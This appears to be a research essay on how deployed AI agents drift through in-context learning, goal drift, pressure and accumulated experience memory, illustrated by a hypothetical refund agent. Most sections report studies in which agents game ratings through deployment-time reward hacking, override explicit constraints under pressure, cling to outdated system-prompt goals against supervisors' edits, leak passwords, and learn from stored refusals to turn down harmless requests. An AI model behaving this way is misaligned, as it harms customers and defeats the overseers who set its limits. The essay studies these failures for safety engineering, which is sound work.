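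A conventional controller calculates its command from the present error, the accumulated error and the rate at which the error is changing, each multiplied by a number that an engineer has set. These numbers suit a limited range of conditions, so an operator has to retune the controller when the pipe's behavior moves outside it. An adaptive controller adjusts itself after one initial tuning. This might remove hazards from operators' interaction with the controller, such as bad or late retuning, but the added complexity might create new ones. In terms of Leveson's list, the adaptive controller gives maintainers fewer opportunities to modify it badly but introduces adaptation by the machine itself.

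Barrett and colleagues look at change during operation from the human supervisor's side. They filled in a table of factors that can lead to loss of control by asking how an advanced AI under a human controller could cause each part of the control loop to fail. Each row connects a hazard and a control action to a cause and to the AI characteristic behind it. An analyst can start from a hazard and look for its causes, while a regulator can start from a characteristic and trace the hazards it could lead to. One characteristic is that the AI changes through online learning and model updates, and the human controller may not understand these changes or even know about them.

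Barrett and colleagues tried the table on an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agent monitors chats for bomb threats. In one scenario, the agent learns that some patterns in the data predict threats better than the agency's chosen search terms, and begins to rely on those patterns. The human controller notices that the agent no longer flags some of the terms and orders a correction. The correction makes an undetected bomb more likely, because the learning had improved the agent and the controller's process model was out of date. A supervisor who reversed every unexpected change could therefore do harm. They found the table easy to use, but an imaginary case cannot show how often such mistakes happen.

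*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) gives the most direct treatment of a controller that changes in service. It divides a self-adaptive system into a managed system, which does the work, and a managing system, which changes how the managed system does it. The managing system monitors conditions, analyzes them, plans a change and carries it out, using a shared store of knowledge. Most earlier hazard analyses of such systems assumed that the managing system would make its changes correctly. Diemert and Weber treat each part of the managing system as a controller that can issue unsafe commands.

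This version of STPA keeps the usual steps but adds one after modeling the control structure, in which analysts sort every kind of adaptation into four types by its effect on safety. The refund agent could make changes of all four types.

| Type | Which changes the managing system can make | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Changes that do not affect safety-critical functions | It uses a friendlier greeting |
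| I | Changes from a fixed list, each shown in advance to be safe in all conditions | It switches between two eligibility checks that engineers have approved for every case |
| II | Changes from a fixed list, each safe only under stated conditions | It uses a shorter check once the warehouse has logged the returned goods |
| III | Changes that nobody listed in advance or showed to be safe | It writes itself a new lesson in its own words |

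The type determines what analysts must consider. Even with Type 0, the software that gathers measurements could use so much computing time that it delays a critical task. For Type I, analysts ask whether the managing system could apply a change that is not on the list, or whether the list could become corrupted. For Type II, they must also consider whether the managing system's information about current conditions could be late or wrong. With Type III, the system has to assess each change while it is running, so analysts must also ask whether it could switch to a fail-safe configuration too late or not at all. They must check for outdated or conflicting goals as well.

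Diemert and Weber applied the method to three systems. For a simple water heater with Type II adaptation, they found 8 unsafe control actions and 12 loss scenarios. In one scenario, the monitor records a change in the inflow late, so the system chooses the wrong settings and the water overheats. They found 29 unsafe control actions and 33 loss scenarios for a wireless sensor network, and 45 and 60 for an unmanned underwater vehicle, both with Type III adaptation. In one of the vehicle's scenarios, a sensor slows down, but the system wrongly estimates how speed affects the sensor's accuracy. It then speeds up the vehicle and records bad measurements.

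These tests show that analysts can apply the method to quite different systems. Diemert and Weber did the analyses themselves, and they acknowledge that they have not tested whether other analysts would get similar results or whether the method finds more than ordinary STPA. The method covers changes that will happen in operation, but engineers carry out the analysis at design time.

If the refund agent may write any lesson, the shop needs a way to assess each one before it takes effect and a fail-safe configuration to return to, perhaps the same agent with its memory switched off. The shop could instead let the agent choose only from lessons that engineers have approved, which would make the adaptation Type I or II and limit what the agent can learn. The check for conflicting goals also applies, since high ratings and correct refunds are different aims.

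The method fits the agent less well where Diemert and Weber assume that the managing system is separate from the managed one. A single language model may both write the agent's lessons and decide its refunds, so the same flaw could affect both the decisions and the process that should improve them. Within a single chat, a customer's messages can also alter what the agent does next although no part of the software has applied a change, and an analyst has to decide whether that counts as adaptation.

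## Whether an agent that learns in context has a fixed control algorithm

Whether an agent that learns in context has a fixed control algorithm depends on what "control algorithm" means. A shop's refund agent might have had the same weights since March, yet refuse a late return at the start of one chat and approve the same return at the end of another. The shop's engineers can say that the agent has not changed because its weights are the same, while a supervisor who sees both decisions can say that it has.

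### Two descriptions of one agent

Let x be what the agent currently observes, such as a customer's request and the order record, and let c be the context it has accumulated. With frozen weights, the agent's command u is

u = f(x, c)

and after each step the context changes:

c′ = g(c, x, u, r)

where r is feedback, such as the customer's reply. (Shao and colleagues used f for the update rule. Here the update rule is g, and f is the control algorithm.) Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so strictly speaking f gives a probability for each possible command.

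Besides instructions, conversation and tool results, the context c may hold text that the surrounding software adds. In *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), an agent that operates a computer also receives a description of the machine and notices drawn from the software's records. Engineers design how the software assembles c, but the history in c comes from the run and grows with every step.

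The algorithm is fixed as a function of the request x and the context c together, but as a function of x alone it changes with c. Suppose a customer wants to return a working lamp forty days after delivery, when the policy allows thirty. If this is the opening request, c contains little besides the policy, and the agent declines. In another chat, the customer has been complaining for an hour, and the agent has already waived a delivery fee and accepted a different late return. The customer thanked it both times. When the customer then asks to return the lamp, the agent approves the refund. The request and the weights are the same in both chats, but the different histories lead to different decisions.

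Part of c, such as the delivery date, belongs to the agent's process model. Every controller's commands depend on its process model, so a change in this part is not a change of algorithm, just as a thermostat does not get a new algorithm when the room gets colder. One could object that all of c is process model, but the facts about the lamp are identical in the two chats. The chats differ in a record of the agent's earlier generosity, which has no bearing on whether the lamp is eligible. An engineer can therefore hold constant the facts that ought to decide a case and vary the rest of the context. If the command changes, so has the rule that connects facts to commands. However, it is not always clear which text states relevant facts, and a remark like "this customer has always been honest" could be either kind.

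Engineered adaptive controllers also fit both descriptions. For example, a heating controller might issue the command u = kx, where x is the temperature error and k is a number that the controller raises by a fixed rule whenever the error persists. For an error of 4 degrees, the command is 8 when k is 2 and 12 when k has reached 3. If k counts as part of c, the algorithm has not changed. Engineers still call the controller adaptive and need a separate body of theory to show that it will remain stable.

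By the same reasoning, a model that retrains itself every night has a fixed algorithm if its training procedure is fixed and its weights count as part of c. A definition that treats every controller with a fixed update rule as unchanging cannot separate controllers that may drift from those that cannot. Freezing the weights prevents changes from being stored there, but it doesn't guarantee that behavior will stay the same.

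### What in-context learning does

Researchers have two main theories of how text in the context changes a model's behavior. One is that transformers, the networks behind current language models, do something equivalent to gradient descent when they process examples in their context. Gradient descent is the usual way to train a neural network, in which software measures the error on some examples and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald et al., 2022) proposed this theory and showed that one simplified attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different places in the text, can carry out a step of gradient descent on a small implicit model.

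For example, suppose the context contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the implicit model multiplies its input by a number w that starts at 0. With a step size of 0.2, one step of gradient descent gives

w′ = 0 + (0.2 / 2) × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1

For an input of 3, the prediction moves from 0 to 3, halfway to the correct answer of 6, although none of the network's own weights has changed.

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) doubted that models trained on ordinary text learn in context by gradient descent. The supporting experiments had used transformers trained specifically on the kind of task they would later face in context, such as linear regression. In a language model the size of LLaMA-7B, the hand-built weights that implement gradient descent would also require more than 99.99% of the entries in some matrices to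 be zero, and the real matrices are much less sparse. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result whatever the order of the examples, but LLaMA's predictions changed when the researchers rearranged the same eight examples. That does not rule out versions of gradient descent that take examples one at a time. But the researchers also found that learning in context and gradient descent changed the model's output probabilities in different ways, and they concluded that the equivalence was still an open hypothesis.

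A narrower result is now on firm ground. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that a transformer block with a context gives exactly the same output as the block without the context but with altered weights. Let the attention layer turn the current token (a word or part of one) into a vector a without the context and a + d with it. The next layer multiplies this vector by a weight matrix W. Now define

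ΔW = W d aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Because aᵀa = ‖a‖², it follows that (W + ΔW)a = W(a + d), so the altered weights have the same effect as the context. In a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the two calculations agreed to within about a millionth. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025), Goldwaser and colleagues extended the proof to a block modeled on Google's Gemma models.

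The required change in weights depends on the current token as well as the context, so no single edited set of weights exactly reproduces a context's effect. The theorem also holds for an untrained network, so it is not evidence that a model learns anything sensible. But it weakens the argument that behavior must be stable because the weights are frozen, since a change in the weights could have produced any effect that the context has on an output.

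The other theory is that in-context learning works like Bayesian inference, the standard way to revise probabilities in the light of evidence. Xie and colleagues proposed this in 2021. *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) gives a formula for it that, in the notation used here, becomes

p(u | x, c) = Σ p(u | x, z) p(z | c)

where the sum runs over the possible situations z. The model's behavior is an average of what it would do in each situation, weighted by how probable the context makes that situation.

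The refund agent could be working for a shop that sticks to its thirty-day limit or for one that makes exceptions. Suppose it starts with a 1% probability that the shop is lenient, and each exception in the context is five times as likely in a lenient shop as in a strict one.

| Exceptions already in the context | Probability of the lenient shop |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 56% |
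| 4 | 86% |
| 5 | 97% |

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found a curve of this shape in real models, though it rose more slowly because each extra example counted for less. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that suited a personality, such as a psychopathic one. As the number of examples grew, the model's own answers changed slowly, then abruptly, then leveled off. A Bayesian formula fitted to part of the data predicted the probabilities of the model's answers on the rest, with a correlation of 0.98, and also predicted where the abrupt change would come. The researchers tested only models with seven to nine billion parameters, mostly on yes-or-no questions, so the formula may not fit a large agent in the middle of a long task.

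The two theories are compatible in principle, since gradient descent is a procedure that could produce the result Bayesian inference describes. Nobody has established which procedure large pretrained models follow. For a supervisor, the shape of the curve may matter more. In the example, the agent would still behave much like a strict one after the first exception but would lean toward leniency after the third. Ordinary decisions early in a chat are therefore weak evidence of how the agent will decide later.

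### How behavior shifts during a task

In a technical report on goal drift, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had language models manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions set a goal, such as low carbon emissions, and the researchers measured how far the agent's investments departed from it. In one setting, the agent had to pursue profit for some steps before returning to its real goal, low emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right stocks after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, although it sometimes failed to sell all the wrong ones.

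To find the cause of the drift, the researchers replaced the profit-seeking phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier responses with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense responses. The agents seemed to be continuing the pattern of their past behavior, as the refund agent did with the lamp. The researchers called this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

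*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. These models held to a profit goal for 30 steps almost without error, even under pressure to abandon it. But when they took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, several, including Qwen3-235B, continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the experiments.

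Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, after 15 steps. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old one. This is worrying for a safety control structure because editing the system prompt is one of the main ways a supervisor can command an agent. If the shop tightened its refund policy halfway through a long session, the earlier history might influence the agent more than the new policy does. Announcing the change in a separate message might have worked better, but Menon and colleagues did not try this.

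Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, compared how well agents followed explicit constraints, such as a spending limit or a ban on flights, under low and high pressure. They drew 1,000 test cases from three existing collections of agent tasks and their own set of medical scenarios. In the high-pressure cases, urgent requests and obstacles made it harder to complete the task without breaking the rules. Sometimes no plan could satisfy both the user and the rules, and the correct response was to refuse and explain why. Adherence in the table is the average share of applicable constraints that the agent satisfied at each step.

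| Model | Adherence, low pressure | Adherence, high pressure | Goal success, low pressure | Goal success, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 0.545 | 0.609 | 0.690 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.692 | 0.468 | 0.663 | 0.585 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.458 | 0.328 | 0.122 | 0.116 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.431 | 0.397 | 0.481 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.426 | 0.322 | 0.131 | 0.092 |

Adherence fell in every model. An agent could count as successful even if it broke a rule, so GPT-4o's higher success rate suggests that it succeeded more often by breaking rules. Gemini did worse on both measures. All five are older models, and newer ones may respond differently.

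The low- and high-pressure figures come from separate runs, so they do not show behavior changing over time. The evidence for such change comes from a pilot study, in which models satisfied fewer constraints when tasks ran past fifty steps, and from the records of individual runs. In one run, an agent had to get a traveler to Tokyo by nine in the morning without flying. It searched rail routes and found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late. It then reasoned that the urgency justified booking a flight "as an exception". When the request was not urgent, the agent also found no workable rail route, but it refused to book a flight.

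*Agentic Pressure* defines agentic pressure as the work still needed to overcome obstacles divided by the agent's remaining capacity, and predicts that safety will drift once this ratio passes a threshold. Each failed train search adds to the work and uses up capacity. In Rasmussen's terms, the gradient gets steeper as the task goes on.

Better instructions did not improve GPT-4o's adherence to the rules under high pressure. It was 0.511 when Jiang and Tang stated the rules prominently and repeatedly, and 0.529 when they asked the model to criticize its own plan first. Both figures are slightly below the original 0.545, though the differences are small. They also added a separate step before the planning model to remove urgent language and error messages. Adherence under high pressure then rose from 0.468 to 0.558 for Gemini, but only from 0.545 to 0.561 for GPT-4o. This step changed c but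 not the planning model's weights, so part of the problem probably lay in the context, at least for Gemini.

Choices can also shift without any pressure. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers and actions before and after the models accumulated context. After Grok 4 read long political texts, its stated position shifted on 27.2% of survey questions, and its actions, such as which tool it chose for a task, shifted in 23.3% of cases. In longer persuasion attempts, stated positions shifted early, while actions kept shifting as the conversation went on.

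A supervisor therefore cannot rely on asking the agent whether it still accepts the refund policy. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) measures this problem with a "knows-but-violates" rate, which is how often a model can restate its constraints accurately but breaks them anyway.

Some of the decline in long tasks may have nothing to do with learning. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that success fell with the number of dependent steps rather than the length of the context, and that it fell faster when the researchers compressed the context. The study measured task success, not whether agents obeyed constraints. Still, clearing the refund agent's context could remove a bad pattern but also make the agent lose track of the case.

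### Which description suits which purpose

The fixed description works best for version control. If the shop records the weights, the software around the model, the full context and any random choices, an engineer can in principle replay a wrongful refund and find which part of the context caused it. Engineers can also tell whether the supplier has replaced the model, which they could not do if every new message counted as a new version. But a version number for the weights alone does not identify the controller that made the decision.

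For hazard analysis, it is safer to describe the agent's control algorithm as changing, because this gives analysts a reason to put checks outside the agent, such as payment software that can block a refund. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) applies the same principle to a robot arm. Text added later in the task could affect a constraint stated only in the prompt, so the system plans and checks the arm's route with tools that store the obstacle's position outside the conversation.

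Engineers need both descriptions to test the agent. Because f is fixed, they can repeat a test, and its result at a given context remains informative about that context. But behavior shifts with c, so they have to choose the contexts as carefully as the requests. They cannot try every context. If twenty remarks may each be present or absent, there are 1,048,576 combinations, and testing fifty requests with each would take more than 52 million trials.

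A practical approach is to sample contexts from real work. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied a long coding session at twelve points, asked each copy a question and then discarded it, so the test did not affect the session. As a control, they used meaningless filler text of the same length and structure. In 17 of 23 models, the real session moved answers away from the usual assistant style by at least 0.30 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The shift was often present at the first point and did not grow steadily, so testing only the longest sessions would not have shown when it began. The questions were about things like the model's favorite programming language, and a change of style is not a safety violation, but the shop could use the same method to try the lamp request on copies of real chats.

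Testers should also measure more than average scores. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) gave models the same tasks in fresh sessions and in sessions that continued from one task to the next. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4's average success hardly changed, but the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 percentage points.

Regulators have to decide what counts as a change to an approved product. A locked algorithm gives the same output each time it receives the same input and does not change in use. A model with frozen weights can meet this definition if its output is not random and the input is defined as the whole context, but not if the input is only the customer's request. There is a strong practical argument for calling such a model fixed, because otherwise a customer's first message would already modify the product, and no manufacturer could seek approval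 for every sentence. The objection is that an agent could rewrite its own working rules in a memory file every day and still count as locked.

A reasonable compromise would treat text that disappears at the end of a case as input, and text that the agent writes for itself and carries into later cases as a change to the controller. Approval would still require tests across a realistic range of contexts, because the agent can pay a wrongful refund before the chat ends.

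## How stored experience shifts an agent's behavior

Several research groups have measured how an agent's safety changes as its stored notes build up. Most found that agents break constraints more often, even when every note comes from harmless work.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose the shop's refund agent mistakenly refunds a late return, and the customer leaves a five-star rating. A language model summarizes the chat as a short lesson, perhaps that a quick refund settles complaints about returns, and the software stores the lesson in the experience memory. When someone else asks about returning a kettle, the software finds the few stored lessons that most closely resemble the request and copies them into the agent's context. The agent handles the request, and the new chat produces another lesson.

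Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write M for the memory and M(x) for the entries retrieved for a task x. With c for the rest of the context, the agent's command is

u = f(x, c, M(x))

The function f stays fixed while M grows. In an offline system, engineers fill M in advance and then freeze it. In an online system, the agent keeps adding to M as it works.

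The ratings already ignore eligibility, and the later steps can lose more information about the safety constraint. Condensing a chat may remove the circumstances that made a decision correct. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office assistant that processed two emails, one granting an employee £15,000 in severance pay and the other granting a colleague £25,000. Its memory reduced them to a range for "European staff". When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000, which nobody had authorized. Retrieval adds another problem because the software looks for entries on a similar topic, and two requests on the same topic may call for opposite decisions.

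### Copying whatever earned good ratings

Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases, ten each for sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent six past interactions, three successful and three failed, and then a new request. In one service case, a customer only asked about the exchange policy, but the agent issued a refund because refunds had the best record in its past interactions. In a medical case, a user reported a gunshot wound, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. The researchers call this deployment-time reward hacking, in which the agent finds a shortcut to a high score that defeats the score's purpose.

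None of the seven models gave an unsafe response without the memories. With them, human judges counted these unsafe responses in one run:

| Model | Sales (of 10) | Service (of 10) | Medicine (of 10) | Finance (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
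| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The models did best in finance. Shao and colleagues suggest that high stakes trigger a model's safety training more strongly. In one finance case, Claude Sonnet 4 refused to help a user steal from a grandmother's retirement account. Because that request is so plainly criminal, we may learn little from the refusal about how the model handles subtler ones.

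An automated judge scored the main results, and it disagreed with the human judges on at most two cases per model. The setup is a larger weakness, because the researchers wrote the histories by hand so that the bad action had the best record. The service prompt also named the agent "CS-Optimizer-9000" and defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90. The results show that models will readily follow a bad measure when the bad action has the best record in their memory, but they don't show how often real work would produce such a memory.

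Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, ran a 40-case test of the same design on eleven newer models. In customer service, ten of the eleven gave unsafe responses in at most 10% of cases without memories and in at least 90% with them. GPT-5.2's unsafe rate rose from 0% to 100% in customer service and from 0% to 50% in medicine, but stayed at 0% in finance. Claude Sonnet 4.5, in its reasoning mode, stayed at 0% in all four fields, so a model can evidently read such memories without copying them. Liu and colleagues do not explain how. Reminding the models of the risk in writing helped only partly.

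The sales results are harder to interpret because, even without memories, those same ten models gave unsafe responses in 40% to 80% of the sales cases. Each field had ten cases, so a single case changes a result by ten percentage points. The two studies also share several researchers, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

Shao and colleagues also let a memory build up by itself. For 100 rounds, one language model played customers, another played a service agent, and a third rated the agent's answers. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested the service agent on ten requests. Its safety held steady and then collapsed at about round 60. According to the logs, the agent granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating, and then came to associate refunds with high ratings.

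Of these experiments, this one most closely resembles the refund shop, but it is a single simulation with ten test requests. The published method is also puzzling, because the rating instructions in the paper's appendix describe a customer who gives high marks only when a sales representative lies about a drone. If those instructions produced the ratings, the simulated customers were designed to reward misconduct. The appendix may instead contain instructions from a different test.

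### Lessons from harmless work

Ratings that reward violations can obviously make agents less safe. More surprisingly, agents also become less safe after learning from tasks in which nobody did anything wrong.

Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, repair faults in open-source software. It worked through three rounds and stored the strategies that had helped. Its success rate on a set of 50 such tasks rose from 46% to 60%. The researchers also tested it on 160 requests for malicious code. It refused 99.4% of them before it had any memory and 54.4% afterward, while the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent with memory neither refused nor fully succeeded.

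The memory may not account for the entire drop. The prompt in the second test also included an instruction to use past strategies to complete the current task, and this instruction alone might have made the agent more compliant. A test with the same prompt and an empty memory would have shown how much the prompt contributed.

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect more thoroughly. Seven models built up memories from 812 harmless tasks on mock websites, such as an online store and a forum, or from 269 harmless chores in a simulated household. They then faced harmful requests from three benchmarks: 100 browser tasks from BrowserART, 657 risky web cases from Agent-SafetyBench, and 269 dangerous household instructions from SafeAgentBench. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent behaved unsafely, before and after it received the memories.

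| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 → 50 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 → 23 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 → 61 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 → 53 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62 → 76 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62 → 73 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
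| Qwen3-8B | 65 → 77 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

Some of these changes are small. Claude's rise on BrowserART is only six tasks and could be due to chance. But all 21 comparisons showed a change in the same direction, which is very unlikely to happen by chance, even though the models faced the same requests and the comparisons are therefore not fully independent. GPT-4o judged the answers, and Zhao and colleagues report that its verdicts closely matched human judgments.

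### Why memories of success favor acting

To find the cause, three annotators examined cases in which an agent had behaved safely without memories and unsafely with them. In many, the retrieved entry described an action that is usually harmless but occasionally dangerous. For example, one agent was told to light a candle and put it in a cabinet. It retrieved a lesson about activating key components early in a task and planned to follow the instruction. In other cases, the entry only described how to complete tasks. An agent that had to open a cabinet and break a window used a lesson about carrying out steps in sequence.

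These lessons cover how to finish a task but not when to stop. Zhao and colleagues conclude that memories of successful work bias an agent toward acting rather than refusing.

Part of the increase is less worrying, because in some cases the memory mainly helped the agent put its answer into a usable format. These made up 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, and at most 17% of those on BrowserART. The agent had become more competent, but not necessarily more willing to do harm. Low competence may also explain why the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, looked safest in the household before it had any memory, since an agent has to be able to write a workable plan before it can carry out a dangerous one. The harm is the same whether it comes from greater competence or greater willingness, but the remedy might differ.

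Retrieved memories also make the context longer, and long contexts can change a model's behavior on their own. Zhao and colleagues therefore removed the memories and padded the instructions with extra wording of the same average length. On BrowserART, GPT-4o behaved unsafely in 37% of cases at the start, 51% with memories it had gathered online, and 38% with the padding. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the rates were 48%, 64% and 49%. In the household setting, the padding raised GPT-4o's rate from 21.2% to 23.4%, while the memories raised it to 27.9%.

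This is good evidence that the content of the memories matters more than their length, but it does not show which part of the content matters, because the memories came with an instruction to discuss whether to use each one and the padding did not. Retrieving irrelevant memories in the same format would have been a stricter control.

GPT-4o also behaved unsafely more often as the researchers increased the number of retrieved entries, and in the household, agents running on Qwen3-14B did consistently worse with seven or nine entries than with one or three. The reason may be similar to that in the Bayesian example of the lenient shop, where three exceptions tipped the agent toward leniency. If each retrieved entry counts as a little evidence that the right response is to act, several together could outweigh the model's training to refuse.

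### What happens when agents also store refusals

A deployed agent receives harmful requests as well as harmless ones, and it may store how it responded. Zhao and colleagues added 50 harmful tasks to the stream of tasks and controlled what went into the agent's memory. When the memory held records of the agent carrying out the harmful tasks, unsafe behavior kept rising. When it held records of refusals, alone or mixed with records of compliance, unsafe behavior rose much less, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks because it began to refuse some of them.

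The refund agent could make the same kind of mistake. If it stores many lessons about declining late returns, it may refuse a refund to a customer whose goods arrived broken. Stored refusals therefore make wrongful refunds less likely but wrongful refusals more likely, and an engineer who measures only wrongful refunds would see an improvement.

### Telling the effect of memory from other changes

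A rise in violations over several months does not prove that memory caused it, since the work may have changed too. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email assistant on 1,867 messages from one mailbox at the energy company Enron, from January 2000 to August 2001. Violations accumulated both with and without memory. Enron was heading for collapse during this period, and its employees were writing more email about increasingly sensitive matters.

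The researchers solved this by pausing the stream every 200 interactions and testing the agent on the same 40 requests, without letting it store the answers. They counted a violation only when a copy of the agent without memory had answered safely and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored entry. In simulated offices at a medical practice and a university, the violation rate generally rose as the memory grew. It reached roughly 30% to 50% for memory designs that search the whole history, and often stayed between 10% and 20% for a design that keeps only recent exchanges. These percentages overstate the everyday risk because the researchers chose requests on which at least one design had failed in a pilot run. A random sample gave lower rates with the same upward trend.

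Shuffling the stored interactions did not remove the trend for most designs, so the memory's contents mattered more than their order.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues then tested agents that run on a user's own computer and keep their memory in plain text files. In each of 20 tasks, the agent had earlier written itself a note on how to do a routine job, such as checking that a service is running, and following the note could expose a password. The researchers surrounded the note with up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless developer work. They planted fake passwords with unique values so that a program could detect every leak without a judge. Leaks became more common as the memory grew in all seven combinations of model and platform, including those with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and no agent ever pointed out the danger. GPT-5.4 leaked a password in at most 2 of the 20 tasks on one platform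 and at most 6 on the other.

The amount of text may matter here. The researchers suggest that the additional text dilutes the agent's attention to safety instructions, and that constant talk of configurations and services makes handling passwords seem normal. They could have tested these explanations separately by filling the memory with unrelated text, such as recipes. Zhao and colleagues found that padding has little effect, but they added only as much text as a few retrieved memories, so their result does not contradict the dilution explanation.

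### Results on models from 2026

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent test. A simulated personal assistant with access to a user's email, calendar, health and financial records did five ordinary tasks, learned from feedback on them, and then faced five tests in which the same habits might be unsafe. In a version where the assistant could revise how it stored and retrieved memories, it failed 37% of the safety tests overall, with rates of 19% for Grok 4.3, 23% for GPT 5.6 Luna and 70% for Kimi K2.5. Failures often occurred because the assistant had kept a piece of information but lost the circumstances in which it applied.

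A twin that could not learn failed none of these tests, but the method nearly guaranteed that result. Das and colleagues started with tests the twin had passed, then reworded the requests to find versions that only the learning assistant failed. Across all the versions they tried, which is a fairer comparison, the learning assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and their twins failed 833 (24%). That gap is far too large to be chance, but it combines the effects of memory with those of changes to instructions and tools, and the search for failures inflates both rates. Kimi K2.5 graded all the answers, including its own.

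Learning also made the assistants more useful. Across all versions of the experiment, they completed 47% of the later tasks, compared with 36% for their twins, so a company that looked only at completed tasks would have good reason to leave the memory on.

### How well this matches Rasmussen's drift

Most of these agents meet the four conditions for drift. They have more than one way to respond, and they get feedback soon after each task. In the customer-service experiments, the gradient is the rating, and the boundary is hidden because a high rating doesn't show whether the customer was eligible. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the gradient is success at harmless tasks, and the boundary is hidden because those tasks never come near it. Each success adds a reason to act, much as each uneventful flight seemed to justify the longer greasing interval.

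The password leaks fit this account less well. The unrelated notes did not reward the agent for anything, yet leaks increased as the notes accumulated. Safety declined without a gradient, so changing the reward would not stop the decline.

Conversely, an agent can change a great deal without becoming less safe. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where some rewrote the files containing their core instructions. They then gave test models one of the rewritten files, tried 30 attacks using web pages with hidden commands or tricks, and concluded that such changes need not reduce safety. One file and 30 attacks are weak evidence, but the result is what Rasmussen's model would predict if nothing on the network favored weaker defenses.

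The pace of change also differs from Rasmussen's account, in which work keeps moving toward the boundary. In Zhao and colleagues' online experiments, unsafe behavior rose early and then mostly leveled off, though it did not return to its starting point. In their longest run, of more than 800 steps, Qwen3-32B's unsafe rate on Agent-SafetyBench rose only from about 52% to just over 55%. A plausible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that the agent reads only three memory entries at a time. Once the memory holds three encouraging lessons for most kinds of task, further lessons mainly replace similar ones. Such leveling off would be little reassurance to the refund shop, where a wrongful refund earns a good rating and leaves a lesson that makes the next one more likely.

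The collapse at round 60, by contrast, was more abrupt than gradual drift. The agent kept a variation that seemed to work, as people do in Rasmussen's model, but a single well-rated refund was apparently enough to change its behavior.

Good behavior before such an event is weak evidence of good behavior afterward. An agent that grants one unreasonable request in fifty by mistake has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of handling fifty such requests correctly. The shop's supervisor approved the agent after fifty correct cases, many of which were probably ordinary requests that gave it no opportunity to make this mistake. The first mistake might come the following week, and if the customer rates it highly, the mistake rate from then on could be much higher than one in fifty.

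## How changes to weights, tools and workflows shift an agent's behavior

Engineers can't read a change to an agent's weights the way they can read entries in its memory, so they have to rely on tests, which cover only the behavior somebody thought to test.

### Why training on one task changes other behavior

A language model uses largely the same weights for everything it does, so training that improves one kind of answer can alter others. Let L be the model's error on its training tasks and S the probability that it refuses a harmful request. Both depend on the weights. One step of gradient descent changes the weights by −η∇L, where η is the step size and ∇L records how L responds to each weight. The probability of refusal then changes by about

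ΔS ≈ −η ∇S · ∇L

The product on the right is zero only if the two quantities depend on different weights or the effects happen to cancel. Training measures L but not S, so nothing corrects the weights when S falls.

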